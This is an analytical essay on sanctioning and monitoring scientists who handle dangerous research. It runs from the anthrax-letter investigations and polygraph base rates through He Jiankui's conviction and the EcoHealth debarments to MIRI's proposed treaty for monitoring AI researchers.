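In the first four months, eight people gave the FBI Steven Hatfill's name. He had worked at USAMRIID from 1997 to 1999 and had boasted to colleagues that he knew how to turn anthrax into a weapon. In June 2002 agents searched his flat and found detailed instructions for producing anthrax and a harmless powder that resembled it. He had commissioned a study of how an anthrax letter would work and had given presentations on such attacks. Two days before each mailing, he had collected an antibiotic used against anthrax.

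In August 2002 Hatfill became widely known as a "person of interest", a label that is neither a charge nor a finding. Agents searched a pond connected with him and recovered a plastic container that might have been used to fill the envelopes, but they never found evidence linking him to the container. Hatfill lost his job and later reached a settlement with the government.

Investigators eventually found innocent explanations for most of the evidence against Hatfill. He had been taking the antibiotic for a persistent sinus and bronchial infection, and biodefence specialists often gave presentations like his. The genetic evidence mattered most. Agents first assumed that anyone allowed into the high-containment laboratories at Fort Detrick could have taken the strain. By 2007 they had traced the spores to a single flask, and Hatfill had never had access to the rooms that held it.

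The Department of Justice stresses that the task force had enough staff to pursue other leads, including the science that cleared Hatfill, while it investigated him. That may have helped investigators find the truth, but it did not protect Hatfill in the meantime. David Geisen, the engineer banned after the near-accident at Davis-Besse, could contest his ban before a panel of judges. Hatfill had no similar way to contest being named a person of interest, because the label was not a legal order.

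### Bruce Ivins

The flask, labelled RMR-1029, belonged to Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines at USAMRIID for more than 20 years. When scientists grew spores from the letters, mutations made some colonies look different from the rest. The FBI tested samples from other laboratories for four of these mutations and concluded by 2007 that the letters' spores descended from those in Ivins's flask.

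A sample that Ivins gave the FBI became part of the case against him. In February 2002 he submitted material from the flask in the wrong kind of culture tube, and the FBI's repository rejected it. The replacement he submitted in April contained none of the four variants, but a duplicate of the February sample, which an outside scientist had kept, contained all four. The FBI then sampled the flask 30 times by the prescribed method and found at least three variants each time. Prosecutors inferred that Ivins had either ignored the instructions or deliberately supplied a false sample.

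Ivins said that he had not seen the written instructions. He said that if he had prepared the April sample himself, he had probably taken a single colony, as he did in his ordinary work, which would have left out the variants. But twelve days earlier he had attended a meeting at which, according to an FBI agent's notes, his supervisor told the researchers not to take single colonies.

The rest of the case was largely circumstantial, according to PBS's *Secret Reports*. Ivins had worked alone in the laboratory late at night before each mailing, and could not give the FBI a convincing reason. His vaccine programme was in trouble before the attacks and recovered after them. He had a habit of driving long distances to post parcels under false names. The sender of the anthrax letters had used a postbox outside the office of a sorority that Ivins was obsessed with. A critical blog post, emptywheel's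 *New Standard for Justice* (2011), objects that nobody has explained why this obsession would lead him to post anthrax there.

Ivins was also among the USAMRIID researchers who helped the FBI with the investigation. Early in 2002 he told agents that the spores in the letters looked like another scientist's cultures and unlike his own. Investigators had to consult people they might later suspect, because few others understood the material. The same difficulty will arise after any incident in a small, specialised field, which is a good reason to secure records and samples before asking staff to interpret them. The FBI did not lock away Ivins's flask until April 2004, more than two years after it began consulting him.

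The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three months after the FBI had removed the flask from his laboratory, according to CBS News. Investigators had not yet identified the flask as the source. The Army withdrew his access to the Ames strain in November 2007, after agents searched his house, and suspended him from all its laboratories the following March for failing to report an accident immediately.

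By then agents had put a tracking device on his car and were searching his rubbish and reading his emails. In July 2008 he made death threats in a group therapy session. He died by suicide on 29 July, while prosecutors were preparing to seek permission to indict him. The Justice Department later declared that he alone had sent the letters.

In February 2011 a committee of the National Academies found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to prove that Ivins was responsible, according to Physics Today's *Scientific evidence insufficient against Ivins in anthrax case, says independent review panel* (2011). The finding does not clear Ivins, because the FBI had not asked the committee to assess all the evidence. The National Academies note that the committee did not consider handwriting, fibres or behavioural evidence.

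Even a perfect genetic match could have shown only which flask the spores came from, not who had taken them. PBS reports that the FBI eliminated as many as 419 people who could have had access to the flask or to spores that Ivins had shared. The case against Ivins therefore depended on the FBI having excluded every one of them correctly. It may have done so, but no defence lawyer ever had the chance to challenge the exclusions.

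### Why a good test mostly flags innocent people

Both investigations used the polygraph, and by the end of 1999 Los Alamos had begun using it to question scientists. The machine records physical responses such as heart rate while a person answers questions, and an examiner uses these to judge whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) examined whether such tests could find spies among weapons laboratory staff.

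The council's example is an organisation with 10,000 employees, of whom 10 are spies. The share of guilty people in the group, here 1 in 1,000, is called the base rate. A test's sensitivity is the share of guilty people that it flags. Its false-positive rate is the share of innocent people that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged people who are actually guilty then follows from Bayes' theorem:

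guilty share of those flagged = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))]

To catch 80 per cent of the spies, the examiners would have to accept a false-positive rate of about 16 per cent at the accuracy the council assumed. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy, the proportion of spies among those who fail the test is (0.8 × 0.001) / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.16 × 0.999), or roughly one in 200. Among 10,000 employees, the test would flag 8 spies and 1,598 loyal employees.

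The examiners can reduce the false alarms by requiring a stronger reaction before they fail anyone. They then miss more spies:

| | Threshold set to catch most spies | Threshold set to limit false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | About 16% | About 0.4% |
| Spies flagged | 8 | 2 |
| Spies missed | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees flagged | 1,598 | 39 |
| Share of flagged people who are spies | About 0.5% | About 5% |

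With the stricter threshold, the test classifies more than 99.5 per cent of employees correctly, yet it passes eight of the ten spies. Most of the people it flags are still innocent. Only a more accurate test would reduce both kinds of error, and the council thought that polygraphs could not in practice achieve even the accuracy assumed in its example.

The same test is much more useful when there is already good reason to suspect the people taking it. The National Research Council compares staff screening with a criminal investigation in which half of the suspects are guilty. For both cases, it assumes a somewhat less accurate test, set to catch half of the guilty people. In the criminal investigation, 81 per cent of those who fail are guilty, compared with about 0.4 per cent when 1 in 1,000 of the employees screened is guilty.

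The anthrax investigators faced odds close to those in the screening example, because they were looking for one person, or very few, among the 1,040 they considered. A clue that fits only one innocent person in a hundred would still have fitted about ten of them. Several such clues against one person are stronger evidence, but only if they are independent. The clues against Hatfill were partly connected, since a specialist who lectures on anthrax letters is also more likely to own instructions for making anthrax.

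A polygraph could still narrow a search. In the council's example, investigators would look only at the 1,606 people who failed, about a sixth of the workforce, and eight of the ten spies would be among them. The council accepted that a failed test might justify further investigation, but not action against the employee. Doctors can follow an imprecise screening test with a more accurate one, but no such test exists for spies. Repeating the polygraph would probably help less than it seems, because a person who reacts nervously the first time is likely to do so again.

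The National Research Council also thought that polygraphs might deter some spies and lead others to confess, because people believe the machine works. But an agency that shares this belief may relax its other precautions. Good staff may leave after failing a test, and good candidates may avoid jobs that require one. Some errors may also be unfairly distributed. The council found evidence that truthful people from stigmatised groups, and truthful people whom others believe to be guilty, can react in ways that look like deception.

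Ivins passed a polygraph in 2002. When the FBI later suspected him and learned that he had been taking psychiatric medication, it asked two examiners to re-examine the results. Both found "classic" signs that he had used countermeasures, deliberate ways of disguising a lie. They may have been right, and the Department of Justice notes that not all examiners knew how to spot these signs in 2002. But they reinterpreted the results only after other evidence had pointed to him, so the new reading does not independently confirm his guilt.

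In October 2006, the Energy Department stopped using polygraphs to screen people it had no specific cause to test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists polygraphs among ways to check whether AI researchers are obeying a ban, but notes that scientists have not established their reliability for screening.

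### Vetting people who handle dangerous pathogens

After the anthrax letters, the United States tightened its rules on select agents, which are listed pathogens and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or plants. Every organisation that holds them must register with the government. Anyone with access must undergo an FBI security risk assessment, which checks for a criminal history and possible links to terrorism.

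A personnel reliability programme goes much further, and for nuclear and chemical weapons staff it may include psychological examinations, drug tests, credit checks and polygraphs. After Ivins's death, the government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to strengthen checks on everyone working with select agents. The board's report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), advised against a formal national programme.

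The board's members argued that pathogens differ from nuclear material in ways that make such a programme less useful. Most select agents occur in nature, so an attacker may not need a laboratory's stock. They also multiply, so somebody could take a tiny sample and grow a large quantity from it. An inventory is therefore much less informative than a count of warheads, because a complete set of vials does not prove that nobody has taken a sample. A missing vial can still be a good reason to investigate. Federal prosecutors brought a case against Thomas Butler, a plague researcher, over missing samples.

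Research on select agents is also more open than nuclear weapons research. Governments classified nuclear weapons research from the beginning, and its staff expected strict security. Almost all select agent research is unclassified, and much of it takes place in universities, where scientists are used to sharing materials and working with foreign colleagues. The board feared that intrusive checks would drive talented young researchers into other fields and perhaps push some research to countries with weaker rules. It also thought that isolating the remaining scientists from their profession might make an insider attack more likely.

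The board found very little evidence that the additional checks could identify dangerous people. Judging by past cases, it considered the danger from insiders small, and it thought a national programme might harm public health and security more than an insider would. It preferred to improve the existing FBI check and encourage laboratory leaders to take responsibility for their staff. Imperiale's *Public Consultation on Personnel Reliability* reports that people consulted by the board also generally opposed a two-person rule, under which nobody may work with the material alone. Such a rule would at least have addressed the late nights that made Ivins a suspect, without requiring anyone to judge his character.

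The board had weak grounds for treating the very small number of people who failed the FBI assessment as evidence that institutions were already screening their staff extremely well. The number would also be small if the assessment were bad at finding dangerous scientists. The assessment checks for criminal records and links to terrorism, so it would probably not have uncovered what Ivins told his psychiatrist.

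The National Research Council's *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2009) notes that people accused or convicted in several major American espionage and terrorism cases had passed screening when they were hired. The council therefore also considered how employers might monitor staff after hiring them.

The advisory board also recommended shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk, so that researchers working with less dangerous organisms would not face the strictest controls. The government later put the most dangerous agents in a separate class, Tier 1, and introduced continuing suitability checks for people with access to them. These checks cover fewer people than a programme for the whole list would, and they focus on the group in which a missed warning could do more harm. But people who handle the most dangerous pathogens are not themselves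 more likely to be dangerous, so the problem of a low base rate remains.

### The behavioural review of Ivins

In March 2011 a second panel reached a conclusion that seemed to contradict the advisory board's. A federal judge, Royce Lamberth, had authorised it to study Ivins's mental health and suggest how to prevent another attack. Its nine members were psychiatrists, a toxicologist and two American Red Cross officials. The panel found that Ivins already had a long history of mental illness when USAMRIID hired him in 1980. If the Army had known this, he could not have held a secret-level clearance and would not have had access to anthrax, according to the report as quoted by CBS News.

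Ivins had named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms, and she knew he was dangerous in ways his colleagues did not see. The background investigators never interviewed her or read her records. The Army did not require periodic reinvestigation until 2009, the year after his death. Lawfare reports that the panel recommended several changes to how authorities screen people for access to dangerous material.

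The Hospitalist criticised the review because most of the behavioural experts were not certified in forensic psychiatry, and because psychologists who advise the police have guidelines warning that this role can bias their opinions. Readers might also take Ivins's distasteful behaviour as proof that he sent the letters. The panel did not claim that it could recognise future attackers. According to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012), none of the panel's members believed that there is a typical bioterrorist profile.

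The panel studied one man, after the government had decided that he was guilty. It could show which warnings about him the Army had missed, but not how many harmless scientists have a similar history. Without that number, nobody can calculate how many harmless people a broader psychological check would exclude for each dangerous one.

The two reports are more compatible than they appear. The advisory board doubted that new tests could predict who would become dangerous, while the most specific failure the behavioural panel found was that investigators had not followed up information they already had. Interviewing the psychiatrist would have taken little effort and required no new way of predicting behaviour. Barring everyone who has seen a psychiatrist, by contrast, could give scientists the same reason the Germanwings pilot had to hide an illness.

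## Professional, funding and travel bans on biologists since 2018

In November 2018, He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced on YouTube that he had produced the first gene-edited babies. Chinese officials did not have to search for the person responsible, as the FBI had for years after the anthrax letters, but they had to work out which law he had broken and how to stop him from doing it again. American officials later could not show whether coronavirus research had started the COVID-19 pandemic, but they could show that some of the people involved in the research had broken the conditions of their grants.

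### The conviction of He Jiankui

He Jiankui had used CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen point, to alter a gene in human embryos so that the children would resist HIV. The fathers carried the virus, but fertility clinics can already prevent a father from passing it on. The children therefore had little to gain from a procedure whose long-term effects nobody knew. One woman had given birth to twin girls, and another was pregnant.

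In late December 2018 reporters saw He Jiankui on the balcony of a university guesthouse, with about a dozen unidentified men guarding the building. Nobody had announced an arrest or a charge, so it was unclear whether the men were protecting or holding him. Investigators from Guangdong province published their first findings on 21 January 2019. They said he had raised his own money, deliberately avoided supervision and forged an ethics approval. Chinese rules kept people with HIV from using assisted reproduction, so he had arranged for others to give blood in place of the volunteers. The university dismissed him the same day.

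A Shenzhen court tried He Jiankui and two colleagues behind closed doors, citing the privacy of people involved in the case. On 30 December 2019 it sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. Zhang Renli, who worked at a medical institution in Guangdong, received two years. Qin Jinzhou, from the university in Shenzhen, received a suspended sentence of 18 months. The court also confirmed that a third gene-edited baby had been born.

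The court convicted He Jiankui and two other men of practising medicine illegally, under Article 336 of China's criminal law. The article punishes people who treat patients without a doctor's qualification with up to three years in prison, or longer if a patient suffers serious harm. Health ministry rules from 2003 already forbade altering the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no criminal penalty. The court could therefore imprison He for practising without a qualification but not for editing the embryos, and a qualified doctor who did the same thing might have escaped prison.

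China closed this gap with an amendment that took effect on 1 March 2021. The amendment makes it a crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, whatever the offender's qualifications. The maximum prison sentence is three years in a serious case and seven in an especially serious one. Because the offence requires implantation, it does not cover editing an embryo in a dish and then destroying it.

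### What the bans on He Jiankui stopped

The health authorities barred all three men for life from working in assisted reproduction. The science authorities barred them for life from seeking permission to use Chinese human genetic material and from applying for publicly funded research projects. These bans did not prevent He Jiankui from editing animal genes or accepting private money.

He left prison in April 2022, presumably because the court had counted his time in custody before the verdict towards his sentence. Within months he announced a laboratory in Beijing to work on Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease. In February 2023 Hong Kong gave him a visa for talented workers, then cancelled it after he announced it. The application form had not asked about criminal convictions. A private university in Wuhan hired him later that year.

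By January 2026 he was living in a flat in a government-backed research centre north of Beijing and had a bodyguard. An unnamed sponsor paid for both, according to Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн*, which relays an interview he gave to the New York Times. He said that he was working on Alzheimer's disease and muscular dystrophy, using only mice, and that a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen had offered him a job. The science ministry had barred him for life from public research projects. That ban covers applications for projects, so he might be able to take the job without breaking it, but the offer, if he was right about it, suggests that parts of the Chinese state no longer want to keep him out of science. Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known him for years, thought that China now saw him as a potential asset.

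It is hard to tell how much the bans achieved. Nobody has reported He Jiankui implanting another edited embryo, but since 2021 doing so has carried a sentence of up to seven years in prison. His prison term, his notoriety and the new offence may each have been enough to stop him without a lifetime ban. He has not accepted that the experiment was wrong. He told interviewers that people had not been ready for it, and Holod's *Китайский «доктор Франкенштейн» назвал лидера в области генной инженерии* (2026) reports that he took new Chinese rules on biomedical research as a sign that the country was opening up to such work. Those rules forbid altering the DNA of human reproductive cells, but seem to allow some research.

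A ban in China also does not bind clinics in other countries, and restricting his travel more directly addresses the risk that he will work at one. 自由時報's *滿血復活* (2026) reports that he cannot go abroad because the authorities have confiscated his passport. Chinese law lets officials stop people from leaving the country if they are serving a sentence or under criminal investigation, but he finished his sentence in 2022. It also lets them stop anyone whose departure might harm national security or interests, a ground broad enough to cover China's more recent limits on travel by AI staff. Officials have not said which ground applies to him. They are probably not protecting a secret method, since laboratories worldwide use CRISPR.

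Dir.bg's *Бившата жена на създателя на първите ГМО бебета започва бизнес* describes an angry post to President Xi Jinping in which he asked to go to the United States. He stopped posting on social media early in 2026. His former wife, the Canadian entrepreneur Cathy Tie, is now setting up an American company that aims to edit human embryos to prevent inherited disease, if regulators allow it. Even if the authorities keep him in Beijing, other people can still pursue the idea elsewhere.

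Bans on three men could also do little about the supervision of other researchers. In July 2026 a medical school in Shanghai said it was investigating the death of a young girl in a gene-editing trial that a leading expert had run at its affiliated hospital. The trial had no connection with He Jiankui. McCarthy (2026) reports in *Girl's undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that the death had not been disclosed.

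### Debarring the Wuhan institute, EcoHealth and Peter Daszak

Debarment, a ban on receiving US federal grants and contracts, does not require a crime or an accident. In 2014 NIAID, the infectious disease institute of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), began funding a project by EcoHealth Alliance on the risk that bat coronaviruses would spread to people. EcoHealth, a New York non-profit whose president was the British zoologist Peter Daszak, passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in the city where COVID-19 first appeared.

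NIH first tried to end the project in April 2020, a week after President Trump said he would stop the funding. It told EcoHealth that the work no longer matched its priorities. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, later found that NIH had not ended the grant properly. When HHS moved to debar the recipients, it relied on the grant's conditions instead.

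One condition concerned viruses that the Wuhan scientists had built from parts of different bat coronaviruses. If such a virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, they had to stop the experiment and EcoHealth had to tell NIH at once. In one experiment, mice infected with a combined virus had far more of it in their lungs, and became sicker, than mice infected with the original. NIH asked for the laboratory notebooks in 2021 and never received them. HHS suspended the Wuhan institute from funding in July 2023 and debarred it that September for ten years, though the usual limit is three. HHS cited the missing records and the likely breach of the biosafety condition.

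The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) suspended EcoHealth Alliance from federal funding in May 2024 and its president, Peter Daszak, a week later. It accused EcoHealth of supervising the Wuhan Institute of Virology poorly, failing to promptly report a virus's growth in an experiment there, and filing an annual report almost two years late. On 17 January 2025, HHS debarred both from federal funding for five years. EcoHealth had dismissed Daszak earlier that month.

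Debarment rules let an agency hold a person responsible for an organisation's misconduct if he took part in it, knew of it or had reason to know. Daszak was EcoHealth's president and the lead scientist on the grant, so it was easy to show that he had reason to know. David Geisen, the Davis-Besse engineer who won his case because nobody could prove actual knowledge, would probably have lost under these rules.

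EcoHealth and Daszak rejected most of the accusations. They said NIH's computer system had locked them out when they tried to file the late report, although NIH found no evidence of this. They also said they had sent NIH the mouse results in April 2018, that the test had measured the amount of the virus's genetic material and not how well the virus grew, and that the difference disappeared later in the experiment. They pointed out that the notebooks belonged to a laboratory in another country. Their best argument is that NIH received the mouse results and kept paying. The inspector general also criticised NIH for monitoring the grant badly. But this doesn't excuse the late report, and an organisation that passes public money to a foreign laboratory ought to make sure beforehand that it can get the records.

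None of these decisions depended on where the pandemic began. NIH had said that the viruses in the project's reports were too distantly related to SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have become it. American intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin, and mostly hold their views with low confidence. EcoHealth's report would still have been late even if the virus was proven to have come from a market animal, and a proven laboratory leak would not in itself justify debarring Daszak unless it was connected to his conduct.

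Debarment destroyed EcoHealth, which had passed on the grant money, but hardly affected the Wuhan institute, which did the experiments. EcoHealth depended heavily on federal grants, and The Blaze's *Dr. Ebright to 'Rufo & Lomez'* (2026) describes it as defunct. The Wuhan institute had received no NIH money since 2020, so a ten-year ban did not reduce its funding at the time. In February 2025, its scientists and colleagues at other Chinese laboratories reported a newly found bat coronavirus that could enter human cells.

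IBTimes UK's *Ecohealth Alliance Faces Criminal DOJ Probe After Funding Risky Wuhan Lab Research* (2026) reported in July 2026 that the Justice Department was investigating EcoHealth. The investigation may not be new, because a House subcommittee had described one in December 2024. Hart's *Fauci's "Murder Session"* (2026), a newsletter article hostile to Daszak, reported that prosecutors had not charged him by late November 2026.

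### Ralph Baric

The Biden administration began and completed the debarments of EcoHealth and Daszak, so they are difficult to dismiss as a Republican campaign. The case against Ralph Baric, a leading coronavirus researcher at the University of North Carolina, is easier to dismiss that way. In 2015 he and Shi Zhengli of the Wuhan institute published a study of a virus they had made by combining two others.

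*Today Ralph Baric was forcibly retired*, by Nass, one of Baric's critics, quotes a passage from the journal Science about the restrictions placed on him. In April 2025 NIH stopped him from drawing pay from his grants while it carried out a "compliance review". The next month it asked about the 2015 study and possible conflicts of interest, and his university put him on leave and barred him from campus. The university reinstated him in January 2026. NIH then complained that the university had not answered its questions properly, and in May 2026 HHS suspended him from funding and the university put him on leave again. He planned to fight the ban. Nass adds that the university then announced his retirement.

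Baric lost his grant pay more than a year before he received the suspension letter. The safeguards in the debarment rules apply only once the formal process begins. Until then, an agency that calls its action a review can affect a scientist much as a suspension would, without having to prove anything.

RealClearInvestigations' *COVID Cover-Up* (2026) reports that NIH officials believe the evidence shows that Baric's research led to the pandemic. Nobody has proved this, and the article concedes that the origin is still in dispute. If officials pursue a scientist for grant violations because they have already decided that he caused a pandemic, he has reason to doubt that they will consider his answers fairly. The lawyer David Robbins raised a similar concern about another case in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026), saying that debarment "gets complicated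 when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion".

### Prosecutions in 2026

The only conviction so far is that of David Morens, a former senior adviser to Anthony Fauci, who directed NIAID until 2022. Morens pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy in August 2026, according to CBS News' *David Morens, former NIAID adviser, pleads guilty in COVID-19 records scheme*. He had moved his correspondence with Daszak to a private Gmail account so that people could not obtain it under freedom of information law. He did this in 2020, the day after NIH told EcoHealth that its grant was ending. He also admitted accepting wine in connection with his help. He faces up to five years in prison, and Hart reports that the judge has moved his sentencing from November to 3 March 2027.

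The case does not show where the virus came from, and even *MORENS GUILTY*, which welcomed the plea in the partisan newsletter Popular Rationalism, accepts this. The case is another reason to secure records early, though an order in 2020 to preserve Morens's emails would have had to cover his private account.

Fauci appeared before a Senate committee on 29 July 2026 and declined to answer dozens of questions, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself (AP's *Fauci repeatedly invokes the Fifth Amendment in a contentious Senate committee hearing* (2026)). President Biden had pardoned him in January 2025 for any federal offences since the start of 2014. A pardon does not cover later acts, such as a false answer at a new hearing. Congress can also ask a court to compel his testimony, which would limit how prosecutors could use it. Nobody had charged him by late November.

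In June 2026 prosecutors also charged a working scientist, Vincent Munster, with bringing biological specimens into the country without the proper documents. Munster studied dangerous viruses at NIH's Rocky Mountain Laboratories in Montana, and officials had stopped him and a colleague on their way back from an outbreak in Africa. Disinformation Chronicle's *Whistleblower Documents Highlight Serious Safety Concerns for NIH Virus Lab in Montana* reports that he and his colleague each face two felony charges, and that Munster had told officials he had the paperwork. It accuses him of smuggling deadly viruses. Houghton and Allen (2026), in *American Scientists See Prosecutions as Part of Federal Campaign Against Them*, say the vials contained inactivated mpox virus, which could not have infected anyone. A dozen scientists told them that any offence was a matter of paperwork and had put nobody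 at risk.

Customs officers cannot tell by looking whether a virus in a vial is dead, so the documents matter. But a felony charge is severe if the samples were harmless and Munster did not lie about them. One of his former colleagues in Montana feared that the case would help people who want to end the research.

Daszak, Morens and Munster all got into trouble over reports, records or documents. These failures are much easier to prove than the danger of an experiment. A scientist who does something reckless but files every form on time therefore has little to fear from this kind of enforcement.

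### The Fort Detrick closure

On 29 April 2025 HHS stopped all research at the Integrated Research Facility, an NIH laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland that handles viruses such as Ebola. It is separate from USAMRIID, the Army laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked. HHS blamed problems among contract staff that had damaged the facility's safety culture. An unnamed official told Fox News that a worker had poked a hole in a colleague's protective suit during a dispute, and that NIH had placed the facility's director, Connie Schmaljohn, on leave for failing to report the incident promptly.

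If that account is correct, no just culture would protect what the worker did, and the contractor had good reason to dismiss him or her. Putting the director on leave is a reasonable precaution while investigators find out what she knew and when, but it is not a finding against her, and HHS published no such finding when it closed the laboratory. The shutdown also stopped the work of about 170 people, most of whom had nothing to do with the incident.

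In August 2025 NIH moved Heinz Feldmann from the Montana laboratory to run the facility, according to an email published by Disinformation Chronicle. The newsletter also accuses his Montana laboratory of sloppy safety practices. The closure has since become harder to separate from a change in policy. Van Beusekom (2026), in *NIAID Staffers Ordered to Remove Biodefense, Pandemic Preparedness Language on Website*, reports that staff expected NIAID to give less priority to biodefense and pandemic preparedness. A government that wants less research on dangerous viruses has little reason to reopen a laboratory quickly, even after it has dealt with the people responsible for an incident.

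### The executive order of May 2025

Six days after the Fort Detrick closure, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research. It addressed the danger of the experiments themselves, which the cases over late reports and missing permits had largely not covered. It defined dangerous gain-of-function research as work that makes a disease-causing agent more harmful or more transmissible and could have serious consequences for society. It ended federal funding for such research in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight, and paused it in the United States until officials had written a new policy.

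The order also told agencies to write penalties into their life-science grants. A researcher who breaks the new terms may lose current funding immediately and become ineligible for federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also attribute the violation to the researcher's university, which can then lose its funding too. This is the reverse of Daszak's case, in which a scientist was held responsible for his organisation's failures. A university with hundreds of grants at stake will probably watch its virologists closely, and may stop a borderline experiment rather than defend it.

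Ineligibility under the order is narrower than debarment, which applies across the whole government. But the order doesn't specify a notice period, standard of proof or hearing for the accused. Agencies could provide these by using the existing debarment procedure. If they don't, a five-year ban could end a young scientist's career with fewer safeguards than Daszak had.

Researchers also need to know which experiments the order covers. It gave officials 120 days to write a policy that would make this clear, but they missed the September 2025 deadline. By then, NIH had suspended dozens of projects, including studies of tuberculosis. Unclear rules may lead cautious scientists to give up harmless work and allow reckless ones to argue that their experiments are not covered.

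The grant penalties also cannot affect a scientist who raises his own money, as He Jiankui did, and takes no federal funds. The order asked officials for a plan to govern privately funded research, and suggested that this might need new legislation.

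## Proposals of 2025 and 2026 to monitor AI researchers

Since 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, have proposed monitoring AI scientists before any disaster happens. They think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if built with present methods, so they want governments to stop the research that leads to it. They accept that governments do not yet want to do so, which is why it matters whether an accident would change officials' minds.

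### Would a disaster bring restrictions?

In June 2022, people on LessWrong, an online forum much concerned with AI risk, argued about whether an AI disaster would lead to restrictions on research. One pessimistic argument was that governments would do little, since they had done little to prevent another pandemic after COVID-19 killed millions of people. The pseudonymous lc (2022), in *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, thought the 1979 reactor meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania was a better guide. No deaths were conclusively linked to the meltdown, but by lc's account activists then won rules so strict that new plants no longer made economic sense. lc's reasoning was that people see a pandemic as a natural event but can blame a company for an industrial accident. If the media could blame one AI laboratory for millions of deaths, lc expected a near shutdown of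 AI research.

Three Mile Island is weaker evidence than this suggests, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactor orders several years earlier, as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. The new rules also fell mainly on plants and companies. lc did expect the public's anger to reach the engineers, and wrote in the comments that China jails scientists who edit human genes. But the crime China created after He Jiankui's experiment covers implanting an edited embryo, and Chinese laboratories still do a great deal of gene editing.

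Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that nobody knows what would happen. He thought a "warning shot", an event in which people believe AI has caused great destruction, could either delay or hasten the arrival of advanced AI. He was more confident that it would not suddenly make a society that was handling AI badly handle it well. lc agreed with that, and had already predicted that politicians would do many counterproductive things, as they did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They therefore disagreed mainly about how likely heavy restrictions were, and neither expected the restrictions to be well designed.

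Other commenters doubted that everyone would agree on the cause. Donald Hobson imagined a nuclear warhead exploding in a city, with some experts blaming an AI, others blaming hackers, terrorists or bad security, and no agreement a year later. People have argued over the origin of COVID-19 in much the same way. Another commenter, Bucky, expected a large AI disaster to lead to strong rules, but thought that small disasters were more likely and would not. The break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere in 2026 were small by this standard, so they are a better test of Bucky's prediction than of lc's.

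If governments are likely to act suddenly and badly after a disaster, that is a reason to work out the measures beforehand. Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty so that leaders could negotiate and adopt it quickly once they wanted to act.

### The draft treaty

MIRI's technical governance team published the draft agreement in November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as one example of what such an agreement could look like. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of countries and form its first Executive Council, and a technical body would carry out inspections.

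The treaty would limit computing power first. It would forbid anyone to train an AI system with more than 10²⁴ calculations, and inspectors would monitor training above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's advanced H100 AI chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

These limits would lose their effect without restrictions on research, because better methods let developers do more with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a system that now takes 10²⁴ calculations to train would take fewer than 10²², and nobody would monitor the people training it.

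Article VIII defines the research that the treaty would restrict, including methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, ways to train it outside monitored facilities, and advances in designing and making AI chips. A division of the technical body would sort this research into two classes, controlled and prohibited. Scientists could continue controlled research, but their government would have to monitor it and let the division review it. Governments would have to prevent prohibited research and stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing it. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities. The division could move the line between the two classes, so a project that was legal when it began could later be prohibited.

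Article IX would have each country set up an agency to get to know researchers working close to the forbidden topics, explain the rules to them and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or now worked in neighbouring fields, and would track where they were employed. They would also place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI laboratories.

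The treaty would let each country set its own penalties, provided they were proportionate and strong enough to deter. Scher and colleagues say the penalties may need to be severe, and cite the prison terms for disclosing nuclear secrets under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. In a footnote, they suggest that countries might extend the idea of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence.

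Several of the precedents cited in the proposals are less encouraging than the proposals suggest. The proposals cite the ISTC as a precedent for tracking employment, but its monitors could see only the work that the centre paid for. They cite the Alsos Mission, which rounded up the scientists held at Farm Hall, as a precedent for controlling dangerous research, but the Allies could hold those scientists because they were enemy nationals at the end of a war. The draft would also let a researcher's home government oversee the interviews to prevent misconduct by the foreign officials, but in Iraq some scientists were clearly afraid to speak with their own officials in the room.

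### Whistleblowers and asylum

Article X would address some of that fear. It would protect anyone who in good faith gave credible evidence of a violation, including employees, contractors, suppliers and public officials. It would also protect family members and close associates who helped them or were in danger as a result. Governments could not retaliate by dismissing, prosecuting or imprisoning these people or restricting their movements, and a confidentiality agreement could not stop them from reporting. A country that mistreated a whistleblower would breach the treaty.

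Other countries in the coalition would offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, travel documents and a safe route out. The UN resolution on Iraq included no promise of asylum. Scher and colleagues also pointed out that the inspection system for civilian nuclear programmes does not protect informants from their own governments. They considered paying whistleblowers but noted that governments might see this as bribing their citizens to defect.

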